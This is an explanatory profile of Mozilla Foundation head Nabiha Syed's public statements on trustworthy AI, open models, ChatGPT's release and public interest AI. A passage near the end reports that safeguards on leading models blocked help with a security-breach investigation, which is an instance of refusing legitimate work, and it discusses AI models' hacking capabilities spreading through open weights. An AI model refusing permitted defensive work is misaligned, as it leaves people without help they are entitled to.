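# Nabiha Syed's interviews, podcasts and talks on trustworthy AI

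## From The Markup to Mozilla: Syed's public message up to 2024

Nabiha Syed is an American media lawyer who has run the Mozilla Foundation since July 2024. The Foundation, a nonprofit that owns the maker of the Firefox web browser, campaigns for what it calls trustworthy AI. Syed has argued for it in podcasts, on conference panels, in press interviews and at the Foundation's own festival. She talks mostly about power, meaning who decides how AI gets built and what everyone else can do about it. In late November 2026, Mozilla's leadership page still listed her as executive director.

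Syed came to technology through media law. When the Mozilla Foundation (2024) appointed her, it said that she had co-founded a media law clinic at Yale Law School, held the First Amendment fellowship at The New York Times, and worked in private practice. It also said that she had led the legal defence of BuzzFeed, the online news and entertainment company, over its publication of the Steele dossier, a file of unverified allegations about Donald Trump and Russia. The Markup, the newsroom she ran between BuzzFeed and Mozilla, adds that she advised on publishing Edward Snowden's revelations about government surveillance. According to the Shorenstein Center's *Nabiha Syed* (2018), she argued in a Harvard lecture while at BuzzFeed that journalists should be "guides" to information rather than "gatekeepers". Much of what she has since said about technology is a version of that idea.

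### How The Markup worked

The Markup is a nonprofit newsroom that investigates how powerful institutions use technology. Syed joined as chief executive in 2019, and the site launched early in 2020. She and Julia Angwin, its founding editor-in-chief, called their approach the Markup Method, which Nieman Lab described in three steps. Reporters first collect or build a dataset that can test a hypothesis. They then ask outside experts, and even the targets of the investigation, to challenge the findings. Last, they publish the data, the code and a written account of the method, which The Markup said it did "whenever possible".

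An August 2021 investigation of mortgage lending is a fair example of the method, partly because the industry fought back. Emmanuel Martinez, a data reporter, had published a study of racial gaps in lending, and lenders had answered that his data lacked three things they look at: an applicant's debts relative to income, the loan's size relative to the property's value, and the credit score. The government then began to release the first two, and Martinez wanted to know whether accounting for them would make the gaps disappear.

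He started with more than 17 million records for 2019 and kept about 2.4 million applications for ordinary home-purchase loans without government insurance, including only those that ended in a loan or a refusal (Martinez, 2021, *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data*). He then fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each factor shifts the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, with 17 variables, including race. With the other variables held constant, lenders were 1.8 times as likely to turn down Black applicants as White ones. The figure was 1.7 for Native American applicants, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 1.4 for Latino applicants. In Chicago, the figure for Black applicants was 2.5. Strictly, these figures are ratios of odds, which are slightly higher than ratios of probabilities when refusals are uncommon.

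The lenders' trade body replied in MBA Newslink's *MBA Statement on The Markup's 'Flawed Analysis' of Mortgage Lending* that the study still left out credit scores and credit history. Angwin acknowledged the omission in The Markup's *Investigating Racial Bias in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021), explaining that the government removes the scores before publishing the data to protect privacy. She also acknowledged that Martinez could not see the results of the software that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, use to assess applications. He could see only what lenders decided afterwards. Yet the main article's headline referred to a secret bias "hidden in mortgage-approval algorithms". The data support a gap in lending decisions but can't show that it comes from an algorithm.

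Two economists at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, later had access to the scores. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024) studied 4.1 million standard home-purchase applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders refused 5.3 percent of non-Hispanic White applicants, and the rate for Black applicants was 8.4 percentage points higher. Among applicants to the same lender with the same combination of credit score, debt ratio and loan ratio, the gap shrank to 2.7 points, which still made a Black applicant about 1.5 times as likely to be refused. The lenders were right that credit scores matter, and some of Martinez's 1.8 probably reflects them, but they do not explain the whole gap. The remaining gap does not prove discrimination, which Lewis-Faupel and Tenev expressly did not test for. They calculated that another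 hidden factor as predictive as the credit score could not explain the gap in approvals.

The analysis was still influential after its weaknesses were published. The Markup (2023) reported that three federal agencies cited it when they announced a plan against mortgage discrimination. Reporters did the investigation, while Syed ran the organisation. Her own views are in the interviews she gave and the letters she signed.

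### Algorithms, data and ChatGPT

In August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Syed explained The Markup's purpose on an advertising-industry podcast, which the trade publication AdExchanger wrote up as *Speaking Truth To Power, With The Markup's CEO Nabiha Syed*. She said she was as interested in "the tech you've never heard of" as in the big companies. This included the systems that decide whether someone gets an apartment or how a school regards an application. Her main example was a recent finding that 33 of the top 100 American hospitals were sending sensitive patient data to Facebook through tracking code. Patients then sued Meta, Facebook's owner, and several of the hospitals.

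Syed thought that happened because people booking a doctor's appointment don't expect Facebook to find out, and the resulting "surprise and shock" lead to lawsuits and regulatory action. This is a plausible account of how exposure leads to change, but people get used to things, and a practice that everyone already suspects may not shock anyone. She was fairly gentle about the advertising business itself, where she saw "good intentions, clear business need and a lot of unintended bad consequences" and blamed unchecked incentives.

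Syed used harder language in March 2023 at South by Southwest, the Texas technology and arts festival, where she moderated a session on privacy after the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Prosecutors in Nebraska had used Facebook messages between a mother and her 17-year-old daughter as evidence in an abortion case. Syed told the audience that data is no longer the new oil, "it's uranium", dangerous to anyone who mishandles or badly stores it (Lim, 2023, *Cecile Richards, Alexandra Reeve Givens, Nabiha Syed discuss data privacy, reproductive care*). The new metaphor implies that companies should want less data, whereas the old one encouraged them to want more. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the digital-rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, drew the practical conclusion that companies should keep less information about people.

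By then the public argument had moved to generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text and images. Syed first responded by drawing attention back to the present. In *Worried about what AI means for the future?*, a letter to The Markup's supporters dated 14 April 2023, she and Sisi Wei, who had become editor-in-chief, wrote that technology was already doing damage because algorithms were "super-unintelligent". They described algorithms as direct reflections of human decisions. Their examples were patient portals and tax services that leak personal information, and opaque systems for allotting subsidised housing and donated organs.

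The letter's point about responsibility is good. If a person chose the rule that ranks patients for a kidney, then a person can answer for it. The examples are mixed, though. Tracking code on a hospital website is hardly AI, and we can learn little from its harms about what a far more capable system would do. Concern about the present is also no reason to stop worrying about the future. The letter was also an appeal for donations, which may explain why it is so brisk.

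Two months later, Syed's essay of 10 June for The Markup (2023) was more divided. She had enjoyed using ChatGPT to make up bedtime stories, and she thought children who would grow up among AI systems might as well learn early that how a question is framed changes the answer. But she also had doubts. Schools were banning and unbanning the technology, and she asked which pupils they would punish for using it and which they would encourage to experiment. She cited a UNICEF finding that two-thirds of the world's school-aged children had no internet at home. Companies had gathered much of the training data without the explicit consent of the writers and artists who made it. By one estimate for the ChatGPT of that time, a conversation of 20 to 50 questions used half a litre of water.

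Syed did not resolve any of this, and said that mixed feelings were "exactly right". Her ambivalence makes the essay more useful, because it shows that she was never simply an opponent of the technology. Her objections were about who has access to it, who supplied the material and who bears the burden. Privacy had been a large part of her work, but it hardly worried her here because she kept personal details out of her prompts.

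Syed's last Markup-era statement on AI, again with Wei, was about trust. The Markup's *It Isn't News, It's Just Sand* (2023) introduced the phrase "news mirages" for material that looks like reliable local news but isn't. Generative AI, they argued, lets bad actors produce enough of this material to bury real reporting, and careless publishers would add to it. They pointed to product reviews on the Sports Illustrated website by authors whom a contractor had apparently invented with AI, complete with portraits and biographies. In their account, readers both take in false information and lose trust in real news.

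Syed and Wei's answer was to give people tools. The Markup had built Blacklight, which shows the hidden trackers on any website a user chooses, and had helped students, teachers and local reporters measure gaps in internet service without writing code. This approach is practical and follows the Harvard lecture closely, but it puts a lot of the burden on the public, since a person who finds forty trackers on a clinic's website may still need the clinic. The tools and investigations also deal mostly with technology that others have already released, which is the limitation behind Syed's later contrast between before-the-fact and after-the-fact work. In these Markup statements, she said little about who owns the computing power behind AI or about building an alternative.

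### What Mozilla means by trustworthy AI

Mozilla is a group of organisations headed by a nonprofit, the Mozilla Foundation, which gives grants and fellowships and runs the Mozilla Festival. The Foundation owns the Mozilla Corporation, which makes Firefox. The group also includes Mozilla Ventures, an investment fund; Mozilla.ai, which develops AI tools; and the company behind the Thunderbird email program. For most of its history, the Corporation has earned the bulk of its revenue from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. This is uncomfortable for a group that campaigns against the dominance of a few technology companies, because Google is one of them and funds much of Mozilla's work.

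Mozilla defines trustworthy AI as AI that is demonstrably worthy of trust, judged by accountability, user control, and individual and collective well-being. Mozilla was using the term before Syed joined. In a 2020 white paper, the Mozilla Foundation listed seven problems with how companies develop AI. The first was monopoly, since only a handful of companies have the resources to build AI. The paper proposed addressing these problems by changing industry habits, creating new products, building consumer demand, and regulating AI.

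Surman, Bdeir and colleagues updated the paper in *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, shortly before Syed arrived. They defined agency as users regaining control over their experience online, and accountability as companies answering for discrimination, abuse of data or unsafe practice. They also argued that open-source development and wide access to the market are key to achieving both, a claim that was not central to the earlier paper. They placed Mozilla among the "AI realists", between people who want no restrictions on AI and people who fear that it threatens human existence.

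The white paper does not quite justify the word "demonstrably." Its signs of progress concern the whole industry, such as whether regulators can get the data they need, and it sets no standard that a particular system must meet. The case for openness is also disputable. Surman and colleagues answered the worry about misuse by noting that criminals can abuse closed models too. That is true, but a company can cut off a customer who misuses a closed model, while nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

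### The appointment and the essay

The Foundation announced Syed's appointment on 15 May 2024. She would oversee more than 100 employees and an annual budget of $30 million. Her statement best connected the two jobs when she described the "through-line" of her career as how technology can "uplift or stifle human agency". Her call for technology that serves everyone and "not just the powerful few" marked a shift in emphasis.

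The concrete plans for AI came from Mark Surman, the outgoing executive director, who stayed on as president. In his post for the Mozilla Foundation, he gave Syed three initial tasks: to work with other public interest groups to change how people talk about AI; to create and fund open-source and community-led datasets, tools and research; and to build a global community of people committed to responsible technology. She would also run all of Mozilla's philanthropic and advocacy programmes.

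Syed's own essay on joining Mozilla had a different tone. It began with her childhood Compaq computer, on which she spent hours building websites for friends on Geocities, a free hosting service of the 1990s, and writing fan fiction about The X-Files. She valued that anyone could make something without permission on an internet that was open and ran on shared standards. She then described the internet "at its worst", above all surveillance, including surveillance of her own religious community. She wrote that Mozilla was the place best able to help people shape technology on their own terms, and that the wishes of Zuckerberg, Pichai and Musk should not decide what form technology takes.

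The essay mentions AI only in passing, as large-scale systems that society was deploying for the first time. It promises a direction but sets out no programme. Its central memory is also an unreliable guide to AI. In 1997, a teenager with a home computer could publish a web page on nearly the same footing as a company, but training a leading AI model takes money and machinery that very few organisations have, a problem Mozilla had raised in its own white paper. Anyone can tinker with a released model, which is a real freedom, but it depends on somebody with a great deal of money deciding to release one.

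### The cuts of late 2024

Syed took over on 1 July. On 30 October she emailed staff that the Foundation was closing its advocacy and global programmes divisions, according to It's FOSS's *Mozilla Boots Staff Yet Again, Advocacy Unit Shut Down*, and the press reported it within a week. Brandon Borrman, Mozilla's head of communications, confirmed to Silicon Republic that the Foundation was cutting 30 percent of its staff but would not say how many people that was (*Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure*, 2024). Tech.co's *Mozilla Foundation Makes Lay Offs for Second Time in 2024* (2024) put the workforce at around 120, which would mean about 36 jobs. In February, before Syed arrived, Mozilla had already announced about 60 layoffs, mainly in product development.

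In an email to staff quoted by DIGIT, Syed wrote that Mozilla faced a "relentless onslaught of change" in which putting people before profit "feels increasingly radical". She said the moment called for "laser focus", which sometimes meant giving up excellent work "because it won't get us to the next peak". In another email, she said she wanted the Foundation to have a single, powerful narrative. She did not explain in these remarks why advocacy in particular had to be cut, or what the next peak was.

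Among critics, SiliconANGLE ran the headline *Mozilla's open internet advocacy efforts falter* (2024), and Windows Central's *If Mozilla Foundation just laid off 30% of its staff* asked whether the fight for an open internet would continue. Borrman replied, in a comment published in Engadget's *Mozilla Foundation cuts 30 percent of its staff* (2024), that advocacy was still "a central tenet" of the Foundation's work and that the Foundation was "revisiting our approach". DIGIT remarked that he gave no specifics.

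The complaint has some merit. Two of the four routes in Mozilla's white paper, consumer demand and regulation, rely on people whose job is to campaign, and Surman had made Syed responsible for advocacy only months before. Still, a foundation can argue in public without a department for it, and Mozilla had a separate head of public policy, Linda Griffin, whose post was outside the $30 million portfolio that Syed took over. Some of the global programmes division's work also continued after the division ended. The Mozilla Festival, for example, was held in Barcelona in 2025 and again in 2026, with Syed among its speakers.

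## The October 2025 podcast interview: building, scale and restraint

*Unlearning in the AI Era w/ Nabiha Syed at Mozilla Foundation* (2025), a 45-minute episode of the podcast Computer Says Maybe, came out on 31 October, a year after the cuts and a week before that year's Mozilla Festival. In it, Syed told the host, Alix Dunn, what she wanted the Foundation to do next. It is probably her fullest public statement on AI, but Dunn agreed with most of what she said, so objections to her views have to come from other sources.

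### Building before the harm

Syed began with her two professions, law and journalism. She said lawyers mostly seek a remedy after "something bad happened", though they can also sue proactively, and journalists uncover and explain things already under way. She called both kinds of work *ex post* (after the fact) and said she had always wanted to work *ex ante* (before the fact), by building technology around people from the beginning. Mozilla appealed to her because it builds things.

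The contrast is useful but less sharp than it sounds. When patients sue a hospital over tracking code, the lawsuit comes too late to protect them, but it can still deter hospitals that haven't installed the code. Regulation can also act before harm occurs, but it hardly came up in the interview.

Dunn called what Syed had in mind a "reference implementation". In software, this is a working example that shows other programmers how to carry out a standard, and Dunn meant a product that does the same for a political idea. Syed's plan for the Foundation follows this closely. She said civil society (campaign groups, charities and their researchers) had spent a decade successfully persuading people that technology is political. Rather than run an organisation that only raised awareness of this, she wanted to bring in artists, developers, parents and teachers to build alternatives. She thought building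 would also help them argue better, because someone whose product can't exchange data with other products can talk about interoperability from experience.

This is the best reason she has given for the 2024 restructuring, but it is incomplete. People may accept that technology is political and still disagree about every particular political question. The builder with the interoperability problem still needs campaigners to press for a rule. Syed did say that the Foundation still funds fellows who work on reducing harm, work she called "necessary but insufficient".

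Dunn also asked about funding, since building is expensive. Syed named foundations, family offices and rich individuals. Some of these individuals had made money in technology and now wondered whether they were Dr Frankenstein, and Syed said they were. She said many donors liked the new strategy, but she gave no figures. The alternatives to big technology companies would therefore depend partly on fortunes made in the industry, much as Mozilla already depends on Google.

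### Scale, criticism and therapy chatbots

Syed complained that people divide the technology world into "naysayers" and "real innovators", and she said companies that act like monopolies keep the division going because it benefits them. She gave no example, but the incentive is clear enough, since a dominant company gains from any debate in which the only alternative to its product is no product. Between the two camps she saw room for small businesses, nonprofits and code libraries that volunteers maintain "for love of the game".

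She mainly criticized the belief that scale is the only kind of success. She argued that if the biggest company wins, every company wants to grow as fast as possible, and the fastest way to grow is through manipulation and "dark patterns", designs that trick people into choices they would not otherwise make. Companies then regard the people they hurt as a necessary sacrifice, a mentality that she said "broke everything."

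Hypergrowth did break a good deal, but while it explains the harms of consumer services that depend on attention and advertising, it fits some of The Markup's own cases badly. A hospital that leaks patient data through tracking code is careless, and a housing authority with an opaque scoring system may be badly run, but neither is chasing hypergrowth. Syed is also too confident about history. She said that concentrated power grows brittle and that "the many does beat the money every time", but many peasant revolts were defeated. She would like alternatives to exist before public anger turns into another French Revolution, and the case for that doesn't depend on the many always winning.

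Syed sees critics as people who describe the unsolved part of a problem. If an invention is hurting people, she said, "you're not done innovating yet". She regards the research literature on technology's harms as a gift to builders because it documents what isn't working. This is a generous way to read critics, but it is biased toward continuing to build. Some critics want a company to stop, and a builder who treats every objection as a request for a better version will miss that.

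Syed said that some problems may need no technology at all, and gave the example of people who turn to chatbots for therapy. She wants everyone to have good mental health care and knows that many people can't get it. A chatbot might be better than nothing, or it might lead someone to become attached to something that isn't human. She said abstaining was one option, but she had "no answers in this space" and hoped that somebody in Mozilla's community would.

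Much depends on whether the chatbot replaces a professional or no help at all, since some users would otherwise have sought help and others have no prospect of seeing a therapist. Those are questions for clinical research, and a gathering of thoughtful people can't settle them by discussion. Abstention is also easier to recommend to a company than to someone who is lonely in the middle of the night.

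### What should OpenAI have done with ChatGPT?

Dunn then brought up a podcast interview that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave shortly before the board briefly fired him in November 2023. As Dunn remembered it, Altman had said he needed to see how society would use ChatGPT to find the path to a product. Dunn took this to mean generating a lot of harm first and working out the business afterwards. She asked how a company can be careful and still learn from how people use its technology.

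Syed was at first sympathetic to Altman. She had not predicted the pandemic or therapy chatbots, although she had seen the cheating on homework coming. But she argued that a company can still foresee some problems, and that it ought to do "table stakes testing". OpenAI had the money to run focus groups around the world, have people attack the system to find its faults (red teaming), give it to research labs and consult experts in other fields. A therapist might have recognised at once that lonely people would confide in it. She asked, what if OpenAI had taken five years?

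The actual launch of ChatGPT was rather different. According to a press account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, many OpenAI employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice that it had launched on 30 November 2022. Some of those who knew bet on how many users it would have in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million within five days.

OpenAI had set out a serious defence well before Syed spoke. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition to powerful AI is better than a sudden one, because people and institutions get time to adapt and to regulate while the stakes are low. OpenAI (2024) added, in a submission to a US government agency, that a company can learn only so much in a laboratory, since nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. It calls this gradual approach iterative deployment. The company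 also had some experience by 2022, as it had sold developers access to its GPT-3 model since 2020 and had learned about misuse from them.

Syed and OpenAI agree about the limits of prediction but disagree about how many people should take part in the experiment. Her testers would probably have caught the problem of the lonely user, which an expert could anticipate. They would have been much worse at catching the effects of giving every pupil in a school the same chatbot, because those effects only appear once every pupil has it.

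Learning from use is a reason for OpenAI to widen access step by step, but a free website open to almost anyone is a very large step. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued similarly in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that a company that really wanted society to adapt would release one model, wait until society had adapted, and only then release the next. OpenAI had moved more slowly in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a small version and publishing the full model after seeing no significant misuse. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later presented the company's initial refusal to release GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagreed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he thought the staged release already was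 iterative deployment. If he is right, Syed was asking OpenAI to do more of something it had done before.

The five-year period is the weak part of the proposal. Counted from the launch, it would run to late 2027, and a rival could have released a chatbot at any time before then. Dunn said that the other labs were holding back because the technology wasn't ready, but one competitor could end that restraint unless a rule or an agreement supported it, and Syed proposed neither. Long private testing would also have created a form of concentrated power, because a few companies and their invited experts would have known the technology while teachers and legislators had no experience of it.

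Syed's charge of inconsistency still holds, even if the right number is one year instead of five. She said nobody can claim that a technology will change the entire world and also that there was no time to talk to people about it.

### Restraint and open models

Syed then imagined giving everyone nuclear weapons and bioweapons, as in an Oprah Winfrey giveaway, and waiting to see what people did with them. The comparison is extreme for the ChatGPT of 2022, which she had used to make up bedtime stories. She concluded from it that "restraint is also a design principle", a line Computer Says Maybe used to advertise the episode.

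Just before that, she had appealed to the open-source programmers' maxim that with enough eyes on the code, all bugs are shallow. The two ideas are in tension. Syed partly dealt with this by saying that she meant bringing in many different people "in a responsible way" to find the faults, not opening everything up at once. In ordinary open-source software, though, someone reports a bug, the maintainers fix it, and users install the update. Nobody can recall a downloaded model to repair it, which is one reason OpenAI gave for selling access through its own servers, where it could cut off state-backed hackers.

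Mozilla's Firefox browser shows the limits of relying on public scrutiny to find flaws in open code. Anyone has been able to read its code for over twenty years. Yet in April 2026, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, a new Firefox release fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, had found. Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found every one. But there were too few such researchers, and they had too little time.

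Anthropic had given the model that found the bugs only to a small group of partners (TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic's Mythos AI*, 2026). This is close to the staged access Syed had wanted for ChatGPT. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the limited release gave defenders a head start, but that an open-weight model with comparable skills followed about five months later. Its Chinese developer, Z.ai, also showed some restraint by delaying the weights for two weeks and giving selected security partners access first, though it acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model afterwards (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

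Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in this argument. There is also evidence on the other side. Axios reported that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used an earlier Z.ai model to investigate a security breach after safeguards on leading American models stopped them from helping. *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reported that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing concentrated power the clearest argument for open models. Syed also worries about concentrated power.

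Surman offered a way to combine the two in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, published in August 2026. He described openness as a gradient, in which a developer can share any combination of the code, data, documentation and weights. He also wrote that safety depends on the whole system around a model, including its safeguards and moderation. A developer could therefore invite wide inspection early and release the weights late or never. Releasing the weights differs from the other steps because anyone who downloads them can build a new system without the safeguards. For now, the company that made the model usually decides when to release them. Holding them back leaves that company with some of the power that openness was meant to spread, and Syed did not say who should have that power.

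### Readiness before tools

Syed put some of the blame for 2023 on charities and their funders, as well as on Silicon Valley. They had responded to ChatGPT by asking which tool to use, and she thought they had asked too soon. News publishers were especially anxious because the internet had damaged their business once and they did not want to miss the next technology. Dunn also warned about Salesforce, which she said gave charities free software and began charging once they depended on it.

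Syed proposed starting with the organisation instead. When a group of nonprofits expected a workshop on using AI, she declined to recommend any tools and told them to ask the people they worked with where the real friction was. They might find that they lacked usable data, that a spreadsheet would solve the problem, or that they needed a strategic planning consultant. She compared this work to plumbing, which Architectural Digest never photographs but no one would buy a house without. An organisation that did the exercise would benefit whether or not it adopted AI.

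This is good advice, and a later survey of 1,411 developers gives it some support. In Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), developers most often named computing costs (27 percent), security and compliance (26 percent) and maintenance (24 percent) as obstacles with open models. Only 17 percent said the models weren't good enough. The survey covered developers rather than charities, but a small charity is unlikely to find maintenance easier. One part of the advice is dated, because tidy data is less often a precondition now that language models can work with messy documents.

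Syed also had to revise one of her own messages. She was telling a group of young activists how she fell in love with the internet, as she usually does, when a woman raised her hand and said, "I'm glad that you had that. We don't have that." To the woman, the story sounded like someone recalling five-cent soda in the 1920s. Syed told Dunn that she had been "severely wrong". She believed the internet could be good again because she remembered it almost being good, but people who had known only slick products that competed for their attention had no such memory.

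Syed could have taken the objection further. Her 2024 essay on joining Mozilla relied on the same memory, as does some of the case for open source, with its promise of the freedom to look inside a thing and change it. That promise is abstract to someone who has never done so. Syed proposed starting people on tools that need no programming and leading them towards changing the underlying system, so that they gain confidence along the way. This might work, and it also lets young people judge a tool by whether it does what they want, which is a better test than nostalgia.

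### Product-community fit

Asked what the Foundation should be known for in ten years, Syed answered with a phrase, "product-community fit". It is a play on product-market fit, start-up jargon for having a product that enough customers want. Syed thinks the search for a market encourages companies to lock people in. She would ask which community a product serves, what its members want, and whether it keeps responding to them. A tool for a hundred people could be a success, and so could one that a single volunteer looks after. Her model was the local dry cleaner, which serves a neighbourhood and has no plans for world domination. (Dunn replied that Syed hadn't met hers.)

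The dry cleaner is a better example than Syed perhaps intended, because dry cleaners buy their machines from manufacturers who sell to thousands of shops. Community AI similarly depends on models made by others. In 2024, OpenAI put the cost of creating a highly capable model at hundreds of millions of dollars or more, which is more than any neighbourhood will raise.

By 2026, communities could download plenty of capable models. Mozilla put the average gap between open and closed models at about four months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that an open-weight model from June 2026 was about as capable overall as one OpenAI had released the previous December. The order at the top changes quickly. On 1 September, Mozilla counted four closed models followed by four open ones on a widely used index, but by mid-October all of the top eight were closed, according to *Media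 Monitor*. But few community projects need the best model. Mozilla's examples include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them, and a model that diagnoses cassava disease and is small enough to run on a farmer's phone without a signal. These projects would not impress an investor looking for hypergrowth, but they are the kind Syed was describing.

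The dependence remains. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, had open weights, and that Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. None of the sixteen notable open releases it examined included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A community also needs hardware. The best model that runs on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the leader on the same index, while the best that runs on one server scored ten points below.

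Product-community fit is a sensible way to judge what people build with AI, but it does little about who controls the underlying models. It also lacks a test for failure. People may put up with a poor tool because it is free, and the donor who pays for it may never hear their complaints, whereas a business with a bad product eventually loses customers. Syed's answer was to ask the community what it wants and to keep asking. That is feasible with a hundred users, but she did not say what answer should persuade a builder to stop.

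## Paris, The Register and Mozilla Festival: appearances of 2025

Eight months before that interview, Syed joined the same host, Alix Dunn, for a live panel at the end of the AI Action Summit in Paris. France convened the summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 so that heads of state, technology leaders and civil society could discuss AI. It was the third such meeting, after those in Britain and South Korea, and President Macron chaired it with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, according to Creative Commons' *The AI Action Summit Civil Society's Possible Impact* (2025).

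### Public interest AI in Paris

Dunn streamed the panel on YouTube on the second evening, mainly for people who had wanted to attend the summit but didn't. She released it the next day as Computer Says Maybe's *Live Show* (2025). Syed's fellow guests were Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a New York research group concerned with corporate power; Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin; and Astha Kapoor, co-founder of the Aapti Institute, a research firm in Bangalore. Dunn wanted to know what people at the summit meant by "public interest AI", a phrase they kept saying "over and over".

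The show's notes give that question but not Syed's answer. Sandle (2025) reported her assessment of the summit for the news site Digital Journal, writing that AI often feels like a race for economic advantage and that public interest AI had taken centre stage in Paris. Mozilla's examples were two new organisations: Current AI, a foundation with French government backing, and ROOST, which makes AI safety tools that anyone can use. Sandle also wrote that AI's part in strengthening the biggest technology companies had "lingered in the background" at the summit, and that there was little discussion of lost or disrupted jobs. The wording is Sandle's, though Syed has often made the complaint about the biggest companies herself.

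Judging by the money, "centre stage" was a generous description of public interest AI's place at the summit. Mozilla was even more enthusiastic in its blog post *Paris AI Action Summit*, calling the summit "one of the most positive and proactive international gatherings on AI so far". But the same post reports that Current AI began with $400 million, while Macron announced €109 billion of investment in computing infrastructure for AI, more than 250 times as much, though some of that infrastructure may serve the public too.

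In *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West*, Kak and Myers West warned that the "false urgency" of an AI arms race was about to eclipse the Paris AI summit's public interest vision, and that companies and governments were setting the terms of the race elsewhere, in private. Brandusescu and Sieber (2025), in *The Paris AI Summit*, thought the organisers had marketed public interest AI while the underlying message was deregulation. Caribou's *Where are all the people?* found general agreement that the summit had paid too little attention to people and to risk, and mentioned Dunn's panel as a place where this feeling was evident.

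Another panellist, Birhane, gave the fullest answer to Dunn's question in *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, which distinguishes three things people tend to mean by the phrase. They may want to give universities and charities the resources to build their own systems, often copies of what industry already makes; to apply AI to social problems, such as those covered by the United Nations' development goals; or to make existing systems less biased, usually with better data. Birhane objects that all three give the public more AI, or give companies more data, without changing who holds power. Good, representative health data, for example, could improve a company's model and its profits without helping any patients. She would rather fund independent audits, public records of what governments buy, trade unions, lawsuits, and tools that help people refuse a system.

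Birhane thanks Syed for feedback on a draft of this essay, but we don't know how much of the essay Syed accepted. They seem to want different things from criticism. Birhane's motto is "critique is service", meaning service to the public, who get a more realistic idea of what AI can do from journalists and academics than from the companies selling it. When Dunn quoted the motto in October, Syed said that she takes critiques as instructions for building something better. A hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic system needs criticism that shows what the system can realistically do, while the developer needs criticism that shows how to improve it.

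Birhane's point about health data is sound, because a more accurate model can make its owner richer without helping anyone else. But she overreaches when she calls AI technologies "inherently conservative, exploitative", whether civil society or big companies use them. Her own list of things worth supporting includes Māori language technology developed on the principle of "nothing about us without us", which suggests that local control can keep AI from being exploitative.

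That example fits the definition Mozilla later adopted, in which public interest AI is made "by and for communities", especially where the market won't build it for them. This definition is narrower than the Paris slogan and easier to check, since one can ask who wanted a tool and who controls it. It works well for speakers of a neglected language but less well for a government system that screens everyone's benefit claims, which no community asked for and nobody can escape by building another. For such a system, the audits and purchasing records on Birhane's list would do more good, as would the kind of campaigning the Foundation had just cut back.

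### The Register profile

The Register, a technology news site with many readers in IT, profiled Syed later in 2025, after the Foundation had adopted a new visual identity. According to Briefly's *Nabiha Syed remakes Mozilla Foundation in AI, Trump era*, a digest of the profile, she described generative AI as the third technology to stand between people and information, after the browser and social media. Syed said that people used to more or less know what the internet was, but that now there was an "onslaught of AI slop", meaning cheap machine-made text and images, and "surveillance capitalism running amok", meaning businesses profiting from collecting and exploiting personal data. She wanted to go back to first principles and ask why anyone cares about an open web.

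Her sequence is useful because each technology in it makes more choices for the user than the one before. A browser fetches the page the user asks for. A social network picks which posts to show, and a chatbot writes the answer itself, so the user may never see the pages behind it. This shift is awkward for Mozilla. Firefox could compete with much richer rivals partly because browsers follow public standards, so a website made for one generally works in another. Chatbots have no equivalent standard for how they choose and present information. The older technologies are still in use, though. Many people reach chatbots through a browser and see a good deal of slop on social media.

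Slop and surveillance also need different remedies. An open model can help with surveillance, because people who run it on their own computers don't have to send their questions to a company. It can't do much about slop and may well add to it, since spammers can use free models too. The open web isn't an obvious cure either. Syed loved the early internet because anyone could publish without permission, but that freedom also lets a content farm publish ten thousand articles in an afternoon. She knew the problem from The Markup, where she had written about fake local news. Her first principles would have to include some way for readers to tell who is speaking, preferably without everyone needing a large company to verify them.

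In an interview with the design magazine Creative Boom, *Nabiha Syed on how Mozilla Foundation's rebrand signals a spirit*, Syed said the point of technology was "to uplift and serve humans", not "to see what a chatbot can say". For the rebrand, she had asked the designers at Pentagram for something that recalled textiles, with many strands woven together, and for a spirit of "defiant optimism". By this she meant the belief that there will be humans in the future and that technology can be great if people build it with care.

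Few technology companies would disagree with any of that, and Birhane had dismissed "benefiting humanity" as empty corporate PR in the essay Syed commented on. The interview is more informative about dates. Syed said work with Pentagram began in January, while the Foundation was still developing its strategy. She had announced the end of the advocacy and global programmes divisions the previous October, so she closed them before she had settled what would come next. A new director can reasonably decide what to stop first, but that order may explain why the Foundation had so little to tell its critics that autumn.

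### Unlearning in Barcelona

The Mozilla Festival ran in Barcelona from 7 to 9 November 2025, with "unlearning" as its theme. A week earlier, on Computer Says Maybe, Syed had explained the word as a pun on machine learning. It also expressed her view that the habits that led to the present probably won't lead to a better future. She found most conferences too slick and too carefully curated to surprise anyone. She wanted the festival to be "a little sharp, a little raw", with people solving problems together and having difficult conversations about assumptions left over from the early web.

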